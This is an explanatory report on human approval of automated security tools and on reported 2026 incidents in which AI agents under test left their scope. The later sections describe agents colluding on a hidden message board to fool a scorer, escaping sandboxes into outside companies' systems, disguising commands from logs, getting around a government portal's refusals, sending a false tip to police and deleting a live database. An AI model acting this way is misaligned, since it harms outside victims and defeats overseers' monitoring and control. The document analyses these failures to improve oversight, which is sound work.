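Airports have faced the same problem with X-ray operators, who look at thousands of harmless bags for every one with a weapon in it. Many use threat image projection, in which software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the image of a real bag and tells the operator afterwards whether she spotted it. The airport learns how often its staff catch the fake threats, and the operator gets feedback she would otherwise almost never receive. Operators also see targets more often, which may keep them alert.

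A police force could put known false matches into its reviewers' ordinary work in the same way and measure the share they catch. That share determines whether prior approval is worthwhile, and no British force seems to know it. Real errors are too rare to measure it with, since Western Australia's whole force had nine in five months. With 100 planted errors, a force could estimate a reviewer's catch rate to within about ten percentage points. It could then give the work to the people who do best, which White and colleagues' results support.

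The force would have to withdraw every planted match before anyone acted on it, so the method suits desk searches much better than live cameras. Reviewers may also start treating odd-looking cases as tests. Weapon alarms need a broader exercise, because staff in Baltimore County would have passed a drill that tested only whether they could recognise a bag of crisps. The exercise would also have to check whether the cancellation of an alarm reaches the police dispatcher.

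### Publishing the false alerts

Eurasia Review calls for police to publish wrong alerts as a share of all scans and of all alerts, along with the interventions that followed and any serious errors discovered later. Western Australia already publishes enough to calculate the first two figures, which is more than most forces do. Essex Police once reported a single false match in 383,000 scans but later paused its live cameras over problems with the algorithm, so a low rate of false matches per scan is poor evidence that a system is sound.

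Forces should also publish how many wrong alerts their staff rejected before approaching anyone, and how many they discovered only after a stop or an arrest. If Blanch's account is complete, staff in Western Australia rejected none of the nine wrong alerts before approaching someone and discovered all nine only after a stop or an arrest. Sarah Schwartz of Australia's Human Rights Law Centre complains that the force has given very little detail about its safeguards. The force could add both numbers to its internal evaluation of the trial.

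## Can people supervise tools that act in seconds?

Thames Valley Police could have spent another week checking whether Alvi Choudhury had ever been to Milton Keynes, but an analyst who doubts an intrusion alert may have only minutes. If the attack is real, the intruder can copy files and take over more machines while she decides. If the software cuts off a machine that nobody has attacked, it stops a working service, which in a hospital might be the prescription records. Whether a person should approve each action depends on whether the delay or the mistaken shutdown would do more damage, and on how long her decision takes.

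### What waiting costs, and what a mistake costs

The best public figures on response times come from American trials of automatic blocking. An indicator of compromise is a sign of a known attack, such as an internet address that attackers use, and organisations that learn of one try to block it. When state and local governments automated this work in a trial backed by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the average time between identifying an indicator and blocking it fell from three days to about three minutes, according to CISA's *State, Local, Tribal, & Territorial Indicators of Compromise Automation Pilot*. Johns Hopkins APL, the university laboratory that developed the method, reports that earlier pilots in critical infrastructure industries cut response time from 11 hours to 10 minutes, and that some preapproved responses took one second. StateScoop, a news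 site, gives slightly different figures for financial firms, with a drop from 14 hours to about nine minutes.

Very little of those 14 hours was thinking time. They included waiting for somebody to read the alert, meeting about it and typing in the data. Adding a 90-second human check to the three-minute process would make it four and a half minutes, if somebody was already at the screen. On this timescale, automation saves time mostly by removing queues and meetings, and an organisation could achieve part of the same saving by paying for a night shift.

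The argument is much stronger when attackers also automate. In a 2016 DARPA contest, competing machines found, exploited and patched flaws in seconds, as Ghanem recounts. No reviewer could have approved each patch in time. The winning machine then came last in a tournament against human teams, so speed alone wasn't enough to win. Most published figures on how quickly real intruders spread come from companies that sell defences against them, so they warrant caution. But if malicious software doubled the number of machines it had infected every five minutes, a half-hour wait for approval would turn one infected machine into 64.

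Ghanem suggests comparing the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to make it. If the person needs more time than is available, approval in advance isn't feasible, and the operator must either let the tool act within limits or forbid the action.

Mistakes can spread quickly too. In July 2024, a faulty update to a security product from the company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports disruptions at 759 US hospitals, affecting nearly 1,100 services, based on monitoring hospital systems over the internet. Most of those services were nonclinical or impossible to classify, and the measurements don't show how many patients were harmed. The outage didn't result from a mistaken decision to block something, but an automatic tool that wrongly isolated machines across many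 customers could have a similar effect.

### How more requests can mean less oversight

Suppose a tool needs approval 300 times a day. If each request takes 90 seconds to read, reading them all takes 7.5 hours, a whole working day. A reviewer with other duties will have to skim.

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions when she receives few requests, but only 50% when she receives all of them. The operator installs a filter that automatically approves requests that look harmless and forwards the rest to her. The filter mistakenly approves 20% of the harmful actions and forwards the other 80%.

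| Of every 100 harmful actions | Reviewer sees every request | Filter forwards some requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer stops | 50 | 72 |
| Reviewer approves by mistake | 50 | 8 |
| Go ahead without review | 0 | 20 |

The filter lets 20 harmful actions through without anybody looking at them, yet the arrangement as a whole stops 72 instead of 50. In general, filtering catches more if

f × d₁ > d₂

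where f is the share of harmful actions that the filter forwards, d₁ is the reviewer's catch rate when she gets few requests, and d₂ is her catch rate when she gets them all. With these numbers, the filter only has to forward more than 56% of the harmful actions. But if the reviewer could still catch 75% of them on a full day's requests, the filter would make things slightly worse. The comparison also counts all harmful actions equally. If the 20 that nobody sees include the deletion of the backups, stopping 22 more minor mistakes is poor compensation.

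The earlier test of whether prior approval is worthwhile, p × d × H > c, treated the reviewer's catch rate d as fixed. If d falls as requests pile up, each unnecessary request makes every other review a little less reliable, in addition to taking 90 seconds. A manager who adds a request "just to be safe" may not notice the loss of reliability.

Besides getting tired, people monitoring a usually reliable system tend to stop checking it properly. Research by Parasuraman and Manzey, which Ghanem cites, found that this is hard to correct with training. A break helps a tired person more than it helps someone who has approved 2,000 harmless requests in a row and expects the next one to be harmless too.

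Security teams have little attention to spare even before agents start asking them for approval. *CyberAId* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) cites industry surveys in which about two-thirds of teams could not keep up with their alerts, and most breaches followed alerts that nobody had investigated. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists overloaded human oversight as one way that groups of agents can fail.

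### Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer

The calculation above compares only two arrangements. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026), Turan varied the share of actions forwarded and simulated how many dangerous ones would get through.

Turan, an independent researcher, assembled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting a folder, and deliberately included many hard cases. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a threshold went ahead automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer, whose reliability depended on how many requests had come before:

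reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests she can judge perfectly before she starts to tire. With a capacity of 25, she judges every request correctly up to the 25th, then her accuracy falls to 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions forwarded at the best setting | Dangerous actions that got through at the best setting | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
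|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending the reviewer every action did worse than sending her roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of them. When she had more capacity, it made sense to send her more.

Turan also calculated the best threshold for reviewers who never tire, counting a missed action of the worst kind as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. That threshold forwarded almost everything to them. An organisation that ignores fatigue would therefore choose a setting that lets more dangerous actions through if its reviewers do tire.

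These results don't show that real reviewers behave this way. Turan assumed the fatigue formula instead of measuring it, and acknowledges that the main result follows directly from that assumption. The formula has no term for rest, so breaks don't affect the simulated reviewer's performance. The simulated reviewer also starts out making no mistakes, unlike real reviewers. The "dangerous" category includes 52 actions that only needed approval, such as some routine deployments, so a 42% miss rate doesn't mean that disasters occur 42% of the time.

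What counts as a miss is also in some doubt. Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The "pragmatic" reviewer labeled 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the "cautious" one labeled 45 safe. Agreement among all three was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human reviewers might agree more or less than that, but two competent people could plausibly disagree about whether an agent should install an unfamiliar package without asking.

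Turan proposes measuring how real people's reliability changes as they review more actions, which would be a useful next step. Planted errors, which airports use, would work well for this. An employer could insert the same kinds of harmful request early and late in a shift and compare how many its staff catch.

### Do people lose the skills they need to oversee agents?

Turan's reviewer gets worse during a session. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi worry about a slower decline. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who spend their days approving an agent's work stop practising the skills they need to judge it.

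Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" argues that when a machine does the routine work, its operator gets less practice but must still handle the unusual cases, which are the hard ones. An analyst who traces intrusions by hand gradually learns what normal activity looks like on her network. If an agent does the tracing and she approves its conclusions, she may eventually struggle to tell when one is wrong, and a new recruit might never learn how.

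Mitchell and colleagues add that the creator could make this worse, even unintentionally, through a feedback loop. Companies often treat customers' approvals as a sign that an agent did well, and may train later versions on them. But a hurried approval looks the same in the data as a careful one, so training could favour confident, easily skimmed summaries over ones that help a reviewer find mistakes. A sensible creator would at least avoid treating a high approval rate as evidence that its tool is safe.

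This position paper draws on studies of essay writers, programmers and other users of automation, and on people's own accounts of losing concentration, but it doesn't measure security analysts before and after they start using agents. In the most relevant research it cites, experienced developers who supervised coding agents assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. This shows skilled people taking risky shortcuts, but not that they have lost the ability to check properly.

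One reply is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that authorising an agent's actions is more demanding than judging the pages a search engine returns. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. The first point seems right, but it shows only that supervising agents is harder to learn. People do learn hard things if they get feedback on their mistakes, which they don't get when they approve a bad action and never hear about it.

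Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, look more encouraging. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, a shift from being in the loop to being on the loop.

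This is evidence against the simplest worry, that people just stop paying attention. It is less useful as evidence of how well they notice danger. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user may interrupt to get the job finished without having spotted a threat. The figures also don't measure how many harmful actions users missed. People who reach 750 sessions presumably like the tool, and Anthropic, which sells it, argues against rules that would require approval for every action.

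But the same research found less human oversight of complex tasks, a category that includes finding previously unknown security flaws. On Anthropic's public interface for software developers, 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex tasks.

Both accounts could be true, since a user can interrupt more often while understanding less of what she sees. To decide between them, researchers would need to test the same people's unaided work over time. Ghanem recommends a version of this in which everyone who reviews a tool's actions has scheduled practice without the tool and regular tests with planted faults.

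Mitchell and colleagues propose similar practice, along with enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. They also suggest watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same. They admit that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that staff may game it. For example, if a manager rewards long reviews, staff can leave a request open while they answer email.

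The remedies for fatigue and skill loss conflict somewhat, because sending reviewers fewer requests keeps them fresher but gives them less practice. The best answer is probably to keep the live queue short and have reviewers practise on old incidents and simulated attacks, which takes staff time but doesn't slow down the defence.

### Graded authority

The main alternative to having people approve every action is to give a tool more freedom with some actions than with others. Fatouros and colleagues propose three tiers for a defensive platform for banks and other financial firms.

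| Tier | Which actions | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reversible ones, such as blocking a known malicious address or sorting alerts | Nothing beforehand; the system records each decision |
| 2 | Ambiguous cases | Decides when the tool's confidence falls below a set threshold |
| 3 | Severe actions that are hard to reverse | Gives explicit approval first |

Ghanem describes the first tier as an "envelope", a set of permitted actions whose limits an accountable person fixes in advance. The tool acts at full speed inside the envelope, and staff later audit a sample of its actions. An action outside the envelope must wait for approval, and the tool may not take it if there is no time to wait. People therefore decide on a whole class of actions at once, and only a person may change the envelope. The May 2026 guidance from six government agencies is compatible with this, since it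 lets designers decide which actions need approval.

The American blocking pilots relied on a similar idea. CISA notes that organisations often keep an analyst in the loop because they fear blocking something the business needs. It therefore separates "low-regret" actions, which are extremely unlikely to disrupt operations whether or not the intelligence behind them is correct, from "high-regret" ones, which may disrupt them. For example, blocking an obscure foreign address that no employee has ever visited is low-regret even if the address turns out to be innocent, while disconnecting the payroll system is high-regret even if the tool reports a 99% probability that someone has broken into it.

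Johns Hopkins APL describes its automatic feed slightly more strictly, saying it requires both confidence that the indicator is malicious and near certainty that blocking it won't disrupt operations. That seems wise when many organisations receive the same feed, because an address that is obscure to one may belong to a supplier another relies on.

The middle tier is the weakest. It relies on the tool's confidence score, which may be least trustworthy on an unfamiliar attack, when a second opinion would help most. It also brings back approval fatigue. If the threshold sends 300 ambiguous cases a day to two analysts, they will skim cases they are supposed to review. An operator should set the threshold according to how many cases its reviewers can handle and, if too many hard cases remain, hire more people or give the tool less to do.

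Whether an action is reversible also depends on the system around the tool. In 2025 an agent on a coding platform deleted a live database despite a declared freeze on changes. Ghanem points out that the agent could not have undone this, and that the data survived because the platform had kept a snapshot. Operators can often make more actions reversible by keeping better backups, but restoring a system does not always undo the harm. Even if a hospital reconnects a server within a minute, somebody may already have given a patient the wrong dose while the records were down.

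### Isolating a laptop or a hospital server

Suppose that a hospital's defensive software detects a program rapidly encrypting files, which is typical of ransomware but could also be a legitimate backup job. The software can isolate the machine immediately or ask an analyst first. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, D the extra damage a real attack does while the software waits for an answer, and W the harm from isolating a healthy machine. Assuming that the analyst always gets the answer right, immediate isolation is better if

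p × D > (1 − p) × W

which is the same as saying that p must exceed W ÷ (W + D). The figures below are invented.

| Machine and waiting time | Harm from a wrong isolation (W) | Extra damage from waiting (D) | Isolate at once if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop, ten minutes | £200 | £5,000 | 4% |
| Prescription server, ten minutes | £200,000 | £50,000 | 80% |
| Prescription server, one hour | £200,000 | £800,000 | 20% |

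The laptop belongs in the first tier. If the software is wrong, an administrator loses part of a morning before the IT desk reconnects her. A person should still look at the case afterwards, partly to stop the same backup job from setting off the alarm next week.

Whether the software should isolate the server without asking depends on how quickly somebody responds. If an analyst on duty answers within ten minutes, the hospital should let her decide unless the software's confidence is very high. If the request would sit unread for an hour on a Sunday night, waiting is more dangerous than isolating the server, even when the alert is probably false. An understaffed hospital therefore has a stronger case for automatic isolation than a well-staffed one, though it may also be worse at noticing the software's mistakes.

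A hospital may reasonably require a person to approve a tool's actions, even if a calculation of the risks favors letting it act alone. But waiting for approval can also put patients at risk, because an attack may succeed in the meantime. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* cites an average of more than 24 days spent in emergency downtime procedures when a successful attack forces hospitals to use them.

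Ghanem would allow automatic isolation of a live production machine only if automatic restoration exists and somebody has tested it. Otherwise, a person must approve the isolation. For the prescription server, automatic restoration could be a second copy that takes over within seconds. To test it, the hospital would need to disconnect the main server on a quiet night, with clinical staff ready, and time how long the wards are without records.

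The hospital can also limit what the software does automatically. Instead of isolating the server completely, the software might suspend the account that is encrypting files, or block the server's connections to everything except the ward terminals. This might contain much of an attack while leaving prescriptions available. A person can then decide whether to isolate the server completely, with less time pressure.

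The software also seems to need a limit on how many computers it can isolate without asking anyone. Isolating one laptop is a minor inconvenience, but isolating 3,000 because a faulty update made them all look infected would close the hospital. Ghanem includes rate limits in his rules for automatic blocking, and the same idea works here. For example, the software could be required to call somebody after ten isolations in an hour, although waiting for an answer would give a fast-spreading attack more time. The hospital also needs to decide what happens if nobody answers. Microsoft's older approval setting allowed seven days, which would be far too long for ransomware.

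All of this requires the software to identify each machine correctly. If the hospital's inventory still lists the prescription server as a spare office computer, the software will quickly apply the laptop's rule to it without human approval.

### How much of this has anyone tested?

The first tier has the best evidence. The American pilots show that organisations can agree in advance on a class of low-risk blocks and then carry them out in minutes instead of hours or days. The laboratory that reported some of these results also designed the method, but the reduction is too large to be explained by how the results were presented. However, the published times don't show how many intrusions the blocking prevented or how often it cut off something legitimate. The pilots also relied on orchestration software, which connects security products and triggers responses to a threat. The software acted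 on indicators that somebody had already identified, so the pilots didn't test whether an AI agent can safely decide for itself that a server is under attack.

The complete three-tier schemes remain proposals. Fatouros and colleagues plan to validate their platform in four financial settings, including retail banking and high-frequency trading, but have not yet reported results. Under Ghanem's framework, each organisation decides what counts as a serious consequence, so two hospitals could both follow it and put the same kind of server in different tiers.

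Ghanem hypothesizes that when a tool takes many actions within fixed limits, auditing a sample of them will catch more errors than having people approve each one. Approval would catch more if reviewers kept finding the same share of errors as the number of actions rose. An employer could test this by giving two groups of analysts the same stream of requests with the same planted errors. One group would review every request before the tool acted, and the other would audit a sample afterward. The employer would also need to measure the damage the errors caused, because an audit finds a mistake only after the tool has made it.

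## What happened when AI security agents exceeded their authority in 2026?

In 2026, agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered computer systems without the owners' permission. Some of the companies found out weeks or months later because they looked for mistakes only afterwards. The companies, or firms they had hired, were running the agents in tests and internal research rather than for customers, often with safeguards switched off.

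| Whose agents, and what they entered | When the agents acted | Who noticed, and when | When outsiders heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Anthropic, in a review after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July | Late July |
| Google: three companies | May | Google, which took about four months to confirm it | By 24 September |
| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | OpenAI, by 12 August, in a review of old runs | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September; the government told the public on 24 September |
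| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July; OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July |

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the agents were supposed to attack the practice software in each task, inside a sealed-off environment. Staff had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure the most the models could do. Without permission, the agents communicated with one another, took over OpenAI's shared servers and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations.

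Impossible tasks seem to have led the agents to exceed their authority. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the benchmark's creators had warned that some could not be solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, where they traded ways to cheat.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared server, responders discovered that the agents had also taken administrator control of it. Staff rebuilt the server, fixed the flaw they had found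 and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents regained internet access the next day through a different flaw.

People were on the loop, received alerts, and could stop the run. They apparently had no rule to end the test if an agent left its scope. Alerts about hacking also probably looked normal during a hacking test. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

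*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts how OpenAI discovered that it had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, cut off the intruders on 13 July, and announced the breach three days later. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert that seemed unrelated led OpenAI's staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials. When they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, they learned that it had already done so, and realized that OpenAI was the attacker.

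### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they took part anyway because they expected it to help the group. Telling agents the limits of their task may therefore not be enough to keep them within those limits.

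The investigators concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, and hundreds of them attacked a company partly to get around this check, which OpenAI had never switched on.

More worryingly, in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents had made a command appear to do something other than what it did. The investigators saw only small trials of this technique but could not rule out having missed larger fakes. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use a different record from the transcripts that the investigators received. Any later review depends on a log that the agent cannot write to.

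OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which closely match ones METR had already published. OpenAI asked for the seventh. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced their drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of what staff knew in May and June, which does not flatter the company, comes from OpenAI alone.

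OpenAI has since changed how staff should respond to an alert. Monitoring software now reads the agents' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued because nobody thought they needed to stop it. OpenAI claims that the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI had already studied the incident when it made the claim, and a monitoring tool did raise the alarm in June.

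### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the transcripts of its own security tests. Anthropic found that its models had entered the live systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed, according to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026). A set-up mistake had left some test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. TechRadar's opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner.

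In Anthropic's case, unlike OpenAI's, the models had a false description of their environment. An agent that treats a real company's server as part of an exercise has still broken into it, but the people who wrote the instructions are responsible for much of the error. Their share of the responsibility depends on whether the agent found good evidence that the server was real and continued anyway.

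Meta's case also began with a network mistake. According to The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Meta says that Irregular, an independent firm that runs security evaluations for it, accidentally gave one of Meta's models internet access. The model then hacked another company. When one firm builds the model and another runs the test, each can easily assume that the other has checked the connection. Somebody could check it before every run by trying to reach an outside website from inside the test environment, which takes about a minute.

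TechRadar reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm that a Gemini model had breached three companies in May. The article also describes another Anthropic case, in which a model sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July and nobody noticed for 72 days. A company that searched its logs only for intrusions could easily overlook a false tip.

### The Medicare portal

The agent that entered the Australian portal was an internal OpenAI model, not a security tool, and it lacked the safeguards that public versions have. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine and allowed it to use the internet. The portal offers researchers aggregated statistics. When it blocked some of the agent's requests, the agent got around the blocks and read non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent also created a small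 test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor.

OpenAI's delay in notifying Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, drew more criticism than the damage did. Press reports put the delay at 84 days, but it was 83 if the dates of the breach and the notification are both in Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, in a review that covered billions of old runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The company apparently did not know about the breach for up to 54 days, then took at least 29 more to email the agency.

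The agency added to the delay by taking almost 36 hours to read OpenAI's email, which had gone to an address for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wants the inquiry to establish why government systems had not detected the intrusion.

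On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. Cases that affect outsiders go on what it calls a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Announcing an unrepaired flaw would help other attackers, which is a good reason to delay publicity but not to delay telling the victim, who needs the information to repair the flaw. Albanese said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had accepted that the company's protocols were not good enough.

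### The UK test in July

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, observed the same kind of behaviour in July. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 test runs. The testers had left internet access on and some safeguards off.

The British figure of 10 runs in 122, about 8%, is not the failure rate of any product on sale, because customers normally use a model with its safeguards on. The settings can make a very large difference. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face breach, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that customers get. That factor comes from a different test, so it can't be applied to the British figure.

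The result also depends on the tasks, since an agent asked to tidy a spreadsheet has far less occasion to break into anything than one asked by a tester to attack a system. With only 122 runs, the result would be unsurprising if the true rate in these conditions were anywhere between about 4% and 14%. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs would give a misleading 16%, because several of the actions happened in the same run.

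The rate could also be higher elsewhere. OpenAI found that its agents became more likely to join the message board as they worked longer, so short tests may understate what an agent does over several days. The British result is better evidence that such behaviour occurs outside one company's laboratory than of how often it occurs.

### Which of these could a human approver have stopped?

A misconfigured network let the Anthropic and Meta models reach outside systems. A human approver would have been a poor defence, because she would have had to recognise from the agent's request that the address belonged to a third party. Testing the connection beforehand is easier and more reliable.

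The false description of the setting makes the reviewer's job even harder. If the company tells its reviewers, as it told the models, that everything in the test is simulated, they will approve an attack on a real company because they think the target is fictional. They could catch the mistake only if they looked up who owns the address, or if the software compared every target with a separately checked list.

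In the Medicare case, a human approver might well have stopped the agent. Most people would understand that when a government server repeatedly refuses a request, they shouldn't look for a way around the refusals. A rule could end the attempt after a refusal, or require a person's approval before the agent tries another route. But approval requires someone to be available to review the request. OpenAI found the breach by searching old records, so apparently nobody was watching the run closely enough to stop it.

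The Hugging Face attack was too fast for anyone to approve each step. Hugging Face counted about 17,000 actions in under two days. At 90 seconds each, reading them would take 425 hours, or about nine people working nonstop for 48 hours, even before approval fatigue set in. Asking for approval only when an agent first contacts an outside system would mean far fewer requests. But these agents reached the internet by a route that OpenAI didn't know existed, so that route would have had no approval check.

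Monitoring and the power to stop a run are more useful against an agent that pursues its goal through an exit nobody knew about. The on-call staff on 27 June had both. Pausing the run that day would have delayed OpenAI's measurement of an unreleased model, a tiny setback compared with what followed. But it might not have prevented the breach, since staff did pause on 5 July and resumed two days later without understanding the message board. Before resuming, they also needed to know why the agents were leaving their scope.

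### The American practices of 16 October

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA responded with ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. Their document uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order told federal bodies to make this change in wording.

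The practices define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures, explicit or implicit, must serve to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. A near-miss is an event that does not become an incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

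The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches clearly fit. The events that the on-call staff looked into on 27 June probably do too, because agents had taken administrator control of a shared server the day before. Anthropic's breaches are a little harder to classify, because a company that tells a model to attack a real system, wrongly calling it a simulation, has arguably instructed the attack. But the document's examples include an agent exploiting a weakness that human error introduced, which suggests that the agencies would count Anthropic's breaches.

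Much of the advice responds to the summer's failures. Operators should expect agents to find misconfigurations often, keep logs where agents cannot alter them, and shut down affected runs automatically while pausing similar agents. They should start or resume a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Before restarting, they should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. This check is necessary but not enough, since OpenAI's repairs of 6 July might have passed a replay, yet the agents used a different flaw two days later. Removing hidden communication channels, which the practices also recommend, would have been more useful.

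A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar that the document neglects outside victims. The co-founder writes that the four companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, that the true number is probably more than 80, and estimates that about half of the incidents affected an outside party. The document is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but none of those outsiders was doing either when it was hit. The definition also leaves out an agent that obeys malicious instructions planted by an attacker, although such an agent may do the same harm to the company it breaks into.

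The charge is partly unfair. The practices tell companies to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. But the practices are voluntary, so a company that waits 83 days faces no penalty under them.

The co-founder's best point is that many organisations delete their security logs after 90 days, so the evidence may be gone before they can investigate. If Services Australia had deleted its logs on that schedule, it would have begun losing the records of 19 June on 17 September, three days after its staff started checking OpenAI's report. The companies that Google's model entered in May would have had no logs of the breach left by the time Google confirmed it. The article advises organisations to keep logs for longer and to make their own records of what agents do in their systems. This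 is sensible advice, though it comes from a security firm. It also leaves victims paying for protection against tests they had no part in, and quick notification would cost them less.

NIST is considering expanding its general advice on incidents to cover misuse and malfunctions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Who is liable when an agent breaks in?

National Law Review's contributors expect courts to treat the October practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, which would matter mostly in civil cases. Criminal liability is harder to establish. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing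 that accounts of the summer's events involving OpenAI would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

The difficulty with Ohm's comparison is intent. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. An employee who broke into Hugging Face would know what he was doing, but nobody at OpenAI is known to have asked for the attack, and the company says nobody there knew about it until a week after it ended. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not rely on the Act as it stands for these cases.

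Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks the first company could say it did not know its agents might do such a thing, but that after three or four cases this excuse is gone. This is a strong argument that the companies were careless, but it is weaker as proof of a crime, because knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that a particular agent is entering a particular server. A prosecutor would do better to ask what staff had already seen. In May some of OpenAI's agents were using strangers' Hugging Face credentials, and at about that time an internal team noticed forbidden internet access. If any staff recognised what the agents were doing and let it continue, the company would find it much harder to deny knowledge.

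Mondaq suggests that a company that switches off safeguards but leaves a network connection open could fall under the Act's provision on recklessness. But recklessness in that provision applies to the damage, and the access itself must still be intentional, so the problem of intent remains. Victims can also sue for their losses under the Act, but they would face the same problem.

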